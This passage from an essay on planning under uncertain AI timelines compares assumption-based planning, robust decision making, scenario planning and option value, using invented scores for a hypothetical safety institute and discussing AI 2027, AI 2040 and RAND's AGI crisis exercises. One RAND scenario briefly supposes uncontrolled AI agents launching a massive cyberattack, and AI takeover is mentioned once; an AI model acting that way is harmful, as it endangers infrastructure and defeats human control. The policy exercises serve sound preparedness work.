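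For assumptions that are both, the planner chooses warning signs to watch, such as the weather forecast. She also takes shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for it to fail. Repairing an unreliable car is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

A three-year course for safety researchers depends on transformative AI not arriving before the students finish. An institute has little influence over the arrival date, but it can hedge by teaching the most urgent skills first, so that students who had to stop after a year would still be useful. The course also depends on somebody hiring its graduates, which might not happen whatever the arrival date. ARIA's planned £18m award had this kind of weakness, because it depended on a specialist team getting ahead of the AI companies.

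Dewar reports that a typical exercise uncovers at least one or two hidden assumptions that matter. In 1987 his team noticed that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and its writers changed the doctrine to address this. But finding a weak assumption is of limited use without time to act on it. In late 2000 the team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed a continuing boom. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

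This record comes from the method's developers. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and that even watching one plan for years would prove little without a competing plan for comparison. They ask instead whether planners find the method useful.

### Running each plan through many futures

Assumption-based planning relies on people to imagine how a plan might fail. RDM adds a computer that can try far more combinations of assumptions than a committee could. In 2003 Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed that planners stop asking what the distant future will bring and ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests. The method has four main steps:

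1. The people involved list what they can't control, what they could do and how they would measure success. Analysts build a model that links the three.
2. Analysts run each plan through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failure from success.
4. Planners amend the plan to cope with those conditions, or invent a new one, and test it in the same way. They weigh any extra protection against its cost, and repeat the process until they settle on a plan.

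*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making as running the analysis backward, because it begins with a plan instead of a prediction. People can take part without first agreeing on a forecast.

Their main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. In 2005 the agency made a plan that ran to 2030 and ignored climate change. Two years later RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, counting it as a failure in any future where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

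Costs were high only when three of the six uncertain factors occurred together: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, the share reaching underground stores dropped by at least 3%, and climate change disrupted imported water more than expected. The agency could now plan for that combination without deciding how likely it was.

RAND then tried keeping the plan's early investments, checking every five years whether supply was falling too far behind demand, and investing more if it was. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also invested more at the start in recycling and in storing water from wet years. That version failed in 25 futures. Further measures could have removed almost all the remaining failures, but they would have been harder to carry out.

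These figures are RAND's simulation results for its own method. Failing in 25 of 200 futures means a 12.5% chance of failure only if all 200 are equally likely. Most of the improvement came from checks every five years, which an agency planning to 2030 could make several times. An AI safety institute might get one such check, or none, before transformative AI arrived.

RDM can also show that a decision depends on a different uncertainty from the one people are debating. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost taxpayers money because they assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most, the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses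 that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. A safety institute might similarly find that its choice depends less on when AI arrives than on whether work done for an early date is still useful later.

### Three plans and three arrival periods

Suppose an institute is choosing among three plans. Sprint puts everyone on emergency measures that would be ready within months. Build trains researchers over several years. Mixed runs a smaller training course whose students work on the emergency measures as they learn. The table shows invented scores for each plan if AI arrives early (before January 2029), in the middle (from then until January 2033) or late. Higher scores are better.

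| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 70 | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Build | 5 | 50 | 90 | 65 |
| Mixed | 50 | 48 | 60 | 30 |

Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. If AI arrives late, Build scores 90 and Sprint scores 20, so Sprint's regret is 70. Mixed is never the best plan, but its regret is only 20, 2 or 30, depending on when AI arrives. A planner using the minimax regret rule chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is Mixed. She doesn't need to assign probabilities to the arrival dates.

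Planners who have probabilities can instead compare expected values by multiplying each score by the chance of that arrival period and adding the results. RDM can also use probabilities, but the analyst tries many sets of them instead of trusting one. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, illustrates the method with a study that compared carbon taxes with a combination of taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The analysts tested both policies in 1,611 futures, then mapped which did better for each pair of probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for slow adoption of new technology by markets. The combination did better when both probabilities were moderate or high, so people who disagreed about the exact figures could still agree on a policy.

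The next table does the same for the institute, with three possible forecasts.

| Chance of early, middle and late arrival | Sprint | Build | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 43 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 56 | 27 | 50.4 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 31 | 69.5 | 55.4 |

These could be the views of three forecasters on the same day or of one forecaster on three different days. A plan that holds up when forecasters disagree will also hold up when one of them adopts another's view. The best plan changes with every revision, from Mixed to Sprint to Build. But Mixed is never more than about 14 points behind the best plan, while Build can be 29 points behind and Sprint more than 38.

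The planner therefore has less reason to switch if she starts with Mixed. If her forecast changes from the first row to the second, moving from Mixed to Sprint would gain her 5.6 points, so she should keep Mixed if the disruption of switching would lose her more than that. If the forecast then changes to the third row, moving from Mixed to Build would gain her 14.1 points, which may be worth the disruption. If she had already switched to Sprint after the first change, moving to Build would now gain her 38.5 points, and she would probably have to go through the disruption of a second switch.

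Mixed has the highest expected value over a fairly wide range of forecasts. If the chance of arrival in the middle period is 40%, Mixed leads as long as the chance of early arrival is between about 25% and 45%. Using Kokotajlo's March 2026 figures of 28%, 35% and 37%, Mixed would beat Build by 53 points to 52.2.

RAND researchers often recommend another rule, robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that is good enough in the widest range of futures. If 45 points is good enough, Mixed passes in all three periods, Build in two and Sprint in one. If the institute needs 65 points, Mixed never passes, while Sprint and Build each pass once. The choice of plan therefore depends on the threshold the planner sets.

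### When the compromise is a poor plan

Now suppose Mixed scores only 25, 25 and 30, perhaps because the course is too small to attract good teachers and the students are too inexperienced to finish the emergency measures. Its regret is then 45, 25 or 60. The largest of these, 60, is still smaller than Sprint's 70 and Build's 65, so a planner who wants the smallest worst regret would still choose Mixed.

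She would be making a mistake, because the weaker Mixed has an expected value of 26.5 on the first forecast, 25.5 on the second and 28 on the third, below both rivals every time. No set of probabilities would make it the best of the three, because tossing a coin to choose between Sprint and Build gives a better average score in every period, with averages of 37.5 for early arrival, 45 for middle and 55 for late. The original Mixed beats the coin toss in all three. A planner considering a compromise can quickly test it by comparing it with a coin toss between the extremes.

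An argument about *AI 2027* centered on whether good compromises exist at all. A critic who writes as titotal had criticized the scenario's timelines model in detail, especially its assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. He worried that people were making serious life decisions based on a poor model, and advised them to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could go very badly if they turned out to be wrong.

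Someone who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but doubted the advice. This person replied that governance plans that hold up across arrival dates may not exist, or may not be much good in any future. Political options over the next two to five years are very different from those over two to five decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state policy or ally with the current administration. Someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a long time gaining expertise in industry or a federal institution. Someone preparing for both could be badly placed for either, like the institute with the weaker Mixed.

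The reply also pointed out that doing nothing is risky too. Most people have done almost nothing to prepare for AI, so the few who saved less or put off having children because of a short forecast might be the more robust planners. The writer thought those choices seemed like reasonable hedges that would do no permanent harm if AI came late. That is a fair answer to titotal about some private decisions, though putting off children for several years is not always reversible. The writer was less sure about governance, and conceded that overreacting to short timelines there might do more harm than underreacting, for example by damaging people's credibility.

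Lifland, who helped build the model that titotal criticised, largely agreed with the advice. With some exceptions, he thought people should avoid actions that would backfire if timelines were long. He complained that titotal had not given a probability for AGI by 2030, which matters a great deal in deciding what to do. He also thought it hard to make robust plans without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility is.

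The example supports Lifland on this point. If the only compromise is the weaker Mixed, the institute has to choose between Sprint and Build, which requires some view of the arrival date. But a rough estimate may be enough. With a 40% chance of arrival in the middle period, Sprint has the higher expected value if the chance of early arrival is above about 34%, and Build does if it is below. A planner who puts the chance of early arrival at 10% or 60% doesn't need a more precise forecast to choose between them.

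A planner near 34% has a much harder time because even small revisions can reverse her choice, and both of Ben's large ones would have. Volatile forecasts do the most harm to planners who have no good compromise plan to stay with.

She could follow titotal's advice by ruling out any plan that does terribly at some date. If she insists on at least 15 points whatever happens, that excludes Build, which scores 5 if AI arrives early. Of the two remaining plans, Sprint does better on all three forecasts. But on the forecast that favours late arrival, giving up Build lowers her expected score from 69.5 to 31. That loss may be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, but not to avoid a wasted year.

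The objection is more convincing for one person's career than for governance as a whole. A new graduate may have to choose between a job with the current administration and a doctorate, while a large funder can support people doing each. Some policies on Brundage's list, such as better risk assessment and coordination between developers, also seem useful on most timelines. The water agency's planners found their final plan by looking at how the old one failed. It wasn't among the plans they started with, so a list of poor compromises doesn't prove that nobody could devise a better one.

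### Whether "good enough in most futures" is a sound rule

RAND researchers have mostly defended robust satisficing as practical advice. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad asked whether it is also a rational rule for choosing. They thought experience couldn't settle this, because the method was too new and the policies in question take decades to play out.

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a plan that is best on one guess at the probabilities could be disastrous on others that fit the evidence equally well. This is a problem for the usual advice, which the philosopher John Broome gives for climate policy, to make a best guess at the probabilities and choose the plan with the highest expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the different sets of probabilities to members of a committee. Letting the most pessimistic member decide would mean ignoring all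 the moderate ones. It seems better to choose a plan that most members find acceptable.

Requiring a plan to do well in "most" futures may bring probabilities back in. Suppose the institute accepts any plan whose regret is no more than 10. Sprint then passes for early and middle arrival, and Build for middle and late, so each passes in two futures out of three. If the planner divides the early period into three years, Sprint passes in four futures out of five and Build in only two, although nothing else has changed. By counting futures, she has treated each one as equally likely, which assigns the probabilities she set out to avoid.

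Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that if a planner counts sets of probabilities instead of futures, and no set has to be the correct one, then the share of sets that favour a plan is not itself a probability. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, and it doesn't help anyone who counts futures, since exactly one future will happen. Counting AI timeline forecasts can also give one organisation too much weight. If a planner included three forecasts by colleagues at the AI Futures Project and one from the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI Futures Project would get three-quarters of the weight.

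Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should accept a "good enough" plan when a better one is available. The economist Herbert Simon argued that looking for the best option takes time, so a person searching through options one by one should stop at a satisfactory one. That reason no longer applies once the planner has all the plans to compare. If the threshold is 45 points, a plan that scores 46 at every date meets it as often as the original Mixed plan, even though Mixed scores higher at every date. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the threshold as a minimum and using other grounds to choose among the plans that meet it.

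Voting gives planners a better defence against results that depend on how they divide up the options. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefers a tax alone. If each member votes only for a favourite, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. This split is much less likely if members can approve every option they find acceptable. Planners can divide almost any policy into several versions, so they need a rule that gives the same result however they divide it.

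Robust satisficing passes this test only if the threshold for "good enough" is fixed, but RAND usually defines that threshold by regret, which depends on the other plans available. Minimax regret has the same weakness. If Sprint and Build are the only plans, Build has the smaller worst regret, 65 against 70. Adding a third plan, Gamble, which scores 80 if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise, raises the best possible early score to 80. Build's worst regret then rises to 75, while Sprint's stays at 70. The planner would switch from Build to Sprint because of a plan she would never choose, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

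Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, particularly where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. In their example, runaway warming that nobody could have prevented makes the Earth uninhabitable. Every plan's regret is zero because no plan would have done better, but the outcome is still a catastrophe. Similarly, an institute that looked only at regret could be satisfied with a plan that failed to prevent an AI takeover, as long as the alternatives failed too.

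They don't claim to have justified the rule. Other voting methods need no threshold and might be better still. RAND researchers have also said that RDM is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, not to determine the best strategy. On that more modest view, a planner can use regret to find out when a plan would fail badly, then decide for herself how much that should count.

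### Attempts to use the method for AI

People have recommended RDM for AI policy for several years, but attempts to apply it have made little progress. Two articles based on a 2022 conference talk described how an analyst might simulate governments, companies and the public, and look for policies that hold up across thousands of possible futures. One of their examples was the risk of human extinction from AI. The author called the outline very rough and preliminary, and it included no results.

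A more detailed proposal followed in 2026, for an open-source model that could generate tens of thousands of futures so that think tanks could find out in advance where their policies would fail. The effect of a Taiwan blockade on the supply of AI chips, for example, could depend on whether factories survived and what the US government had stockpiled. The author had not seen anyone run this kind of computer analysis for AI governance, and didn't know whether think tanks would have time to use it. The proposal also warned that if many think tanks relied on versions of one model, they could all make the same mistake, whereas today their separate errors may partly cancel out.

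Larger organisations have adopted the general idea without the computation. RAND has advised decision-makers to pursue strategies that suit many scenarios instead of betting on one timeline, according to Think Tank Weekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. RAND recommends technical expertise, facilities for testing AI and systems for monitoring it. These would probably be useful whenever advanced AI arrived, but a government would still have to decide how much to spend on each and what to give up.

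Crisis exercises test plans under more pressure. Girven's team runs two-hour exercises about AGI for policymakers and researchers, and Girven reports 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios. Such exercises can show where people hesitate or lack authority, which a computer model probably would not. But nine scenarios are few compared with the 200 futures in which RAND tested one regional water plan.

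The hardest part of a full analysis may be modeling what each plan would achieve. A water agency knows roughly how much water a new recycling plant will supply, but nobody knows how much 50 more safety researchers would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. The scores in the three-plan example are invented, and small changes to them can change which plan scores highest. If the original Mixed achieved 8% less in every period, Build would overtake it on the first forecast, by 48.5 points to 48, though Mixed would still have the smallest worst regret, at about 35. An analyst would therefore have to vary the scores as well as the dates, and might find that uncertainty about what the plans can achieve affects the choice more than the latest timeline revision does.

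## Scenario planning: preparing for several different futures

In scenario planning, people imagine a few very different futures in detail and work out how their present plan would do in each. The method doesn't require a computer model, which makes it useful in AI safety, where a plan's effects are hard to calculate. American and French government agencies began using it in the 1950s. The oil company Shell, its best-known user, adopted it around 1970 and used it to prepare for a price shock whose date nobody could predict.

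### How Shell prepared for an oil shock

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Shell's first attempts at scenario planning failed. Pierre Wack, an economist, tried the method at Shell's French company before directing the Shell group's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. In France, he and his colleagues combined two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. None of the four resulting scenarios helped managers make decisions. An early set of scenarios for Shell's top management was no more useful.

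The planners then began to separate what was already fixed from what was still open. Wack compares this to forecasting a flood on the Ganges. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper river, anyone who knows the river can say roughly when the flood will reach each city downstream. In the oil market, demand for imports was rising fast. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so both countries had good reason to limit production and raise prices. Wack's team came to see a price shock as fixed, but its date, its size and governments' responses as open.

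In 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when exporters were due to renegotiate a price agreement. Its three versions differed in how people responded. The second family showed managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. One version depended on three "miracles": huge oil finds in every region at once, exporters happy to sell oil for money they couldn't use, and no war or accident that required spare supplies.

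In 1973 Shell's planners added two variations that delayed the oil shock by five and fifteen years. These were roughly how long Shell needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off, respectively. The team used them to estimate how much the company would regret preparing too soon. A safety institute could likewise base the delays it tests on its own lead times, which change less often than forecasts do. But both variations tested a late shock, and the real one came in the autumn of 1973, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

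It is hard to say how much the scenarios helped. The account comes from the man who ran them, and he admits that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 set. Some managers believed the warning only after the oil embargo began.

### Three futures for a safety institute

Suppose an institute is deciding whether to enrol students on a three-year course in January 2027. Some of what matters is already fixed, since the students can't finish before 2030 and the United States will elect a new president in November 2028. The institute's staff don't know whether AI will soon do most AI research or whether governments will slow it down. They might describe three possible futures and, as many planners now do, name an early sign of each.

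| Future | What happens | How the course does | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed race | AI does most AI research by 2028, and companies shut outsiders out | It ends too late, and graduates can't get into the companies | Companies keep their best models to themselves |
| Inspected slowdown | Governments limit AI development and inspect data centres | Graduates are in demand, mostly as inspectors | Governments begin talks on inspection |
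| Long plateau | AI becomes an ordinary tool and stops improving quickly | It finishes in time, but donors lose interest halfway | New models do little more real work than old ones |

The institute could use a forecast of the arrival date only to judge whether its students are likely to finish in time. By considering the three futures, it can also see that graduates may need different skills and that money could run out even if there is plenty of time. It could teach inspection in the first year and ask donors to commit all three years' funding at the start.

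Scenario planners often don't say how likely each future is. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* describes a version developed at Oxford in which groups look for futures that are plausible, challenging and useful, because they think nobody can give precise probabilities in turbulent conditions. This only postpones the argument about forecasts. If the institute can prepare for the closed race or the long plateau but not both, it needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely.

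A computer search through thousands of futures, as in robust decision making, can find dangerous combinations that no committee would think of. But it can only combine factors that someone has put in the model, and some, such as companies shutting outsiders out, may be easier to imagine than to model. People can keep only a few futures in mind. Wack recommended three scenarios and never more than four, according to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of him. A plan that does well in all three may still fail in a future that the scenarios left out.

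### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Companies can't rerun a decade without scenarios to see whether they would have done worse. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) instead tested whether scenarios change experts' judgement. The researchers ran one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency that were considering investments for the next 30 years. The experts gave their recommendations before the workshop. There, they first studied one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random, and then heard how the investments had done in the other scenarios.

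The experts became neither more nor less confident overall. At the port, their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after. Two earlier experiments with students had conflicting results. In one, business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they became less sure. In the other, psychology students became more confident than a control group in their 50-year forecasts of things such as world population.

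Many individual judgements did change, 55% at the transport department and 70% at the port. But the workshops had no control group, and some people give a different answer whenever they are asked again. The port's questionnaire also offered seven levels of confidence instead of four, which by itself would produce more changes.

The direction of the changes is harder to explain by random wavering. When a group at the port had found an investment useful in its own scenario, 63% of the changed judgements of that investment became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. The question was about the next 30 years, whatever they might bring, so a morning spent on one imagined future had influenced the experts' general advice. Those who started out certain changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the whole group, partly because they had no room to become more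 confident.

The most encouraging result for planners who are unsure of the date came from the federal agency. After 27 experts considered several scenarios, the share of their recommendations for committing to specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65% to 50%. The share for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%. However, the questionnaire identified the flexible strategies, so some experts may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

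*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions.

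In the laboratory study *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a strategy game that they could win only by changing their approach partway through. Considering several scenarios helped them switch, and the size of the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Scenarios may therefore help someone who is clinging to a failing plan. Ben had the opposite problem when he closed his training course after one startling result. Because switching was always right in the game, the study can't show whether scenarios would have kept him from acting too hastily.

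A further risk is that detail can make a story feel more likely while making it less likely to come true. Each added event lowers the chance of the whole story, because all the events have to happen. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although its story was only one of the ways relations could break down.

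### Rehearsing AI crises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises begin on the day of a crisis, so the players don't have to agree on when it will come. By Girven's count, the 52 sessions in their first year totaled more than 1,400 player-hours. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the exercises in *Infinite Potential*. They think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to deal with them mainly in advance, and that it will probably make much of its policy in response to particular incidents, though it can still prepare for those incidents.

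In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, players advise the president as members of the National Security Council. They first face a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. Over four sessions, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they thought the government needed a quick way to identify the attacker. They also asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure and a ready-made plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

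In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have reached it already. Across six sessions, one of the main needs was a credible way to check such claims. In both scenarios, players needed to find out what was happening before they could choose a response, and a government could start building that ability now.

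These findings are the opinions of people in a two-hour game, and RAND's researchers plan to compare more sessions before they judge which policies are best. Even if a game leaves out the date, a government still needs some view of it to decide what to do first, because it could draft a response plan within months but might need many years to strengthen its power and water systems.

Other groups have written scenarios in which the pace of AI varies. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers policymakers five scenarios that differ in how fast AI advances and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. In the "plateau" scenario, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and AI settles into narrow uses. METR's November report of faster progress at Anthropic counts against a plateau by that date, though AI could still stall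 later.

Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) instead fixes the year and varies the speed of AI progress. For a workshop in July 2026, the organisers prepared two versions of 2030, one with slow progress and one with fast, drawing partly on an OECD report. People from unions, companies and civil society were to work backwards from each version to what they should begin in 2026, without having to settle when AGI would arrive. But Wack found that managers who see one optimistic and one pessimistic future tend to plan for something in between, and a slow and a fast version may lead participants to do the same.

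### *AI 2027* and the headlines of January 2026

Wack did not want scenarios to be disguised forecasts, one of which might turn out right. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) intended *AI 2027* to be close to such a forecast. They called the story their best guess and aimed for predictive accuracy, though they also described it as one of many possible futures. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote a hopeful ending and a disastrous one, but both branch from the same story and so share its early date.

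The AI 2027 team had good reasons to be specific. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thought it worth working through the details of even an unlikely story. A specific story also gives critics something definite to dispute, and the team offered prizes for the best alternatives.

The choice of year is harder to defend, because the team kept 2027 after Kokotajlo's median had moved later. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten asked whether the team really thought events would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". A story without surprises also tends to place events too early, because a war, a scandal or a strict new law could delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up. Each of these delays is too unlikely to include in a best-guess story, but there is a good chance that at least one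 will happen.

In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project had released its new forecasting model, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar stories. On 27 January the project responded with a list of errors in the coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied that the team was once confident of a 2027 date. Several papers had compared the year the team previously considered most likely with new figures of a different kind. Several had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's settings. Lifland's AGI median was about four years later than Kokotajlo's at the time, so this mistake could make the delay look larger.

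The group accepted that some of this was understandable, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. The articles appeared even though the group had added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that nobody knew exactly when AGI would arrive and that the team's medians were later than 2027. They misstated how confident the team had been, but correctly reported that Kokotajlo now expected AGI later than he had in April.

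Ord warns that the authors will lose credibility if 2027 passes uneventfully. This reflects the same weakness, since far more people will remember the title than the probability distribution behind it. Based on the group's November forecast, the title may still turn out to be right, and many people would then credit the authors with a precision they never claimed.

### What *AI 2040* does differently

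The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. It presents a plan, called Plan A, and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. A new forecast could show that the plan had become impractical, but not that the group was wrong to recommend it.

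Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains some of its reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. The team estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead with the chips it had hidden. Agreements between rivals also tend to break down. The countries should therefore finish the safety work within a decade or two. Alexander adds that the scenario has superintelligence arrive soon after 2040 only "for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the work takes that long.

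Reporters seem to have understood the difference. Axios' *First look* (2026) called the scenario a prescription, and Semafor contrasted the previous year's prediction with the new call for a temporary pause. Kokotajlo stressed the point again later that month in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce.

Plan A still depends on when AI arrives. The agreement has to come before AI development runs out of control, and Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If AGI came before 2028, governments would have had to start almost at once. The story also assumes that America makes only good decisions, although other countries pursue their own interests. One reader objected that it seems to require political leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of a race with China by 2028. *AI 2040* is also a single scenario, so someone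 preparing for a world without an agreement would need another.

### Would several dates have helped?

If the team had published three versions of *AI 2027* in April 2025, set in 2027, 2031 and 2040, newspapers would have found it harder to report that the team had predicted 2027. When Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, it would have stayed within the published range, and a headline about a "delay" would have been weaker.

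But three dates can also mislead. Wack found that managers who see three futures along a single scale tend to take the middle one as the most likely, so many readers would have expected AGI in 2031. If the versions had differed only in when the same events happened, planners would also have learnt little more from them than from a probability distribution. Wack made the same criticism of scenarios that differed only in whether oil would be $20 or $40 a barrel in a given year.

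Scenarios with different timelines are more useful if the later ones include the changes in government, companies and technology that Ord thinks possible by 2035. Someone planning a career in government could then see that contacts in the current administration would matter in the earliest scenario but probably not in the latest, while knowing how to test AI systems might be useful in both.

The group spent most of a year on *AI 2040* alone, so its forecasts would probably have changed again before it finished a set of three equally detailed stories. Shorter stories would be quicker to write but would leave out many of the specifics that critics could check. A different title would have taken no extra work. The team had considered "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which has no year in it, but fewer people might have read a scenario with that title.

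## Option value: paying to keep choices open

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until the planner knows more. For example, an institute facing three possible futures would waste no effort on the two that don't happen if it could put off its main decision until it knew which one was coming. Option value can make flexibility worth some sacrifice, but only if the planner learns something useful while there is still time to act on it.

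### Choices that nobody can undo

Economists developed the idea for decisions about wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that leaving the land alone therefore has extra value if people will later learn more about what each choice is worth. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that generations of analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their average, which leaves out this value.

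In Fisher's simplest version, the government makes a choice now, then learns the benefits and, if the land is still wild, chooses again. The option value is

E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

where D is the later benefit of developing the land, W is the later benefit of keeping it wild, and E means the average over everything the government might learn. The first term is what it gets by learning and then choosing. The second is what it gets by choosing on the averages. The difference can't be negative, because someone who already knows the answer never has to choose worse than someone who is guessing. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

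In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs $900 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built now is worth $1,100 on average, a profit of $200. A firm that waits a year can build only if the price rises. It makes a profit of $750 half the time and nothing the other half, which is worth about $341 today, more than the $200 from building now.

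The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. Fisher points out that a firm gains nothing by postponing its decision if it has no chance to learn more.

### Waiting to see whether AI comes early or late

Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely. An institute can commit now to long-term building, commit now to urgent work, or wait for a signal and then choose. The first two options have the same scores as Build and Sprint in the earlier three-plan table.

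| Choice | Early arrival | Late arrival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to building now | 5 | 90 | 47.5 |
| Commit to urgent work now | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Wait for a clear signal, then choose | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Wait for a signal that comes very late | 10 | 80 | 45 |

Waiting lowers the score even when the signal is clear, because urgent work that starts late scores 50 instead of 70 and building that starts late scores 80 instead of 90. Waiting still scores 17.5 points more than the better commitment. The institute should therefore be willing to give up to 17.5 points for the freedom to wait, for example by paying more for a short lease or for staff on one-year contracts.

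In the last row, the signal comes so late that urgent work achieves almost nothing. Waiting then averages 45, less than the institute would get by committing immediately to building, so flexibility is worth nothing. Waiting is better only if urgent work that starts after the signal still scores more than 15.

A signal can also be wrong. Suppose that, when started late, building scores 0 if AI arrives early and urgent work scores 10 if AI arrives late. Waiting then beats committing to building immediately only if the signal is right more than about 71% of the time.

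Economists use "option value" for two quantities, which differ under these scores. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of waiting. An institute that waited and learnt nothing could do no better than start building late, which scores 40 on average. Learning is therefore worth 25 points to an institute that waits, but waiting gains it only 17.5. It should compare the price of flexibility with the net value of 17.5.

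Flexibility is also worth less to a planner who already leans strongly toward early or late arrival. With a clear and timely signal, waiting is best if the chance of early arrival is between about 18% and 75%. In March 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029. If that date is the cutoff for "early", waiting beats building by only 5.4 points.

### How far a forecast should move before the plan changes

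An institute that is already running a programme faces a related choice about whether to continue it each time the forecast changes. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it, while the price of its product moves randomly. The firm should enter only when the price is some way above the level that would just cover its costs, including interest on the cost of entry. It should leave only when the price is some way below the level at which leaving would just pay. Between these two prices, it should keep doing whatever it is already doing. Dixit found that this range could be wide even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

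For example, an institute is running a training course when a new forecast puts urgent work 10 points ahead of it. Switching loses 6 points. Next quarter's update is equally likely to raise or lower that lead, and it will be the last. Waiting for the update loses 1 point, because the institute spends the quarter on the less useful programme.

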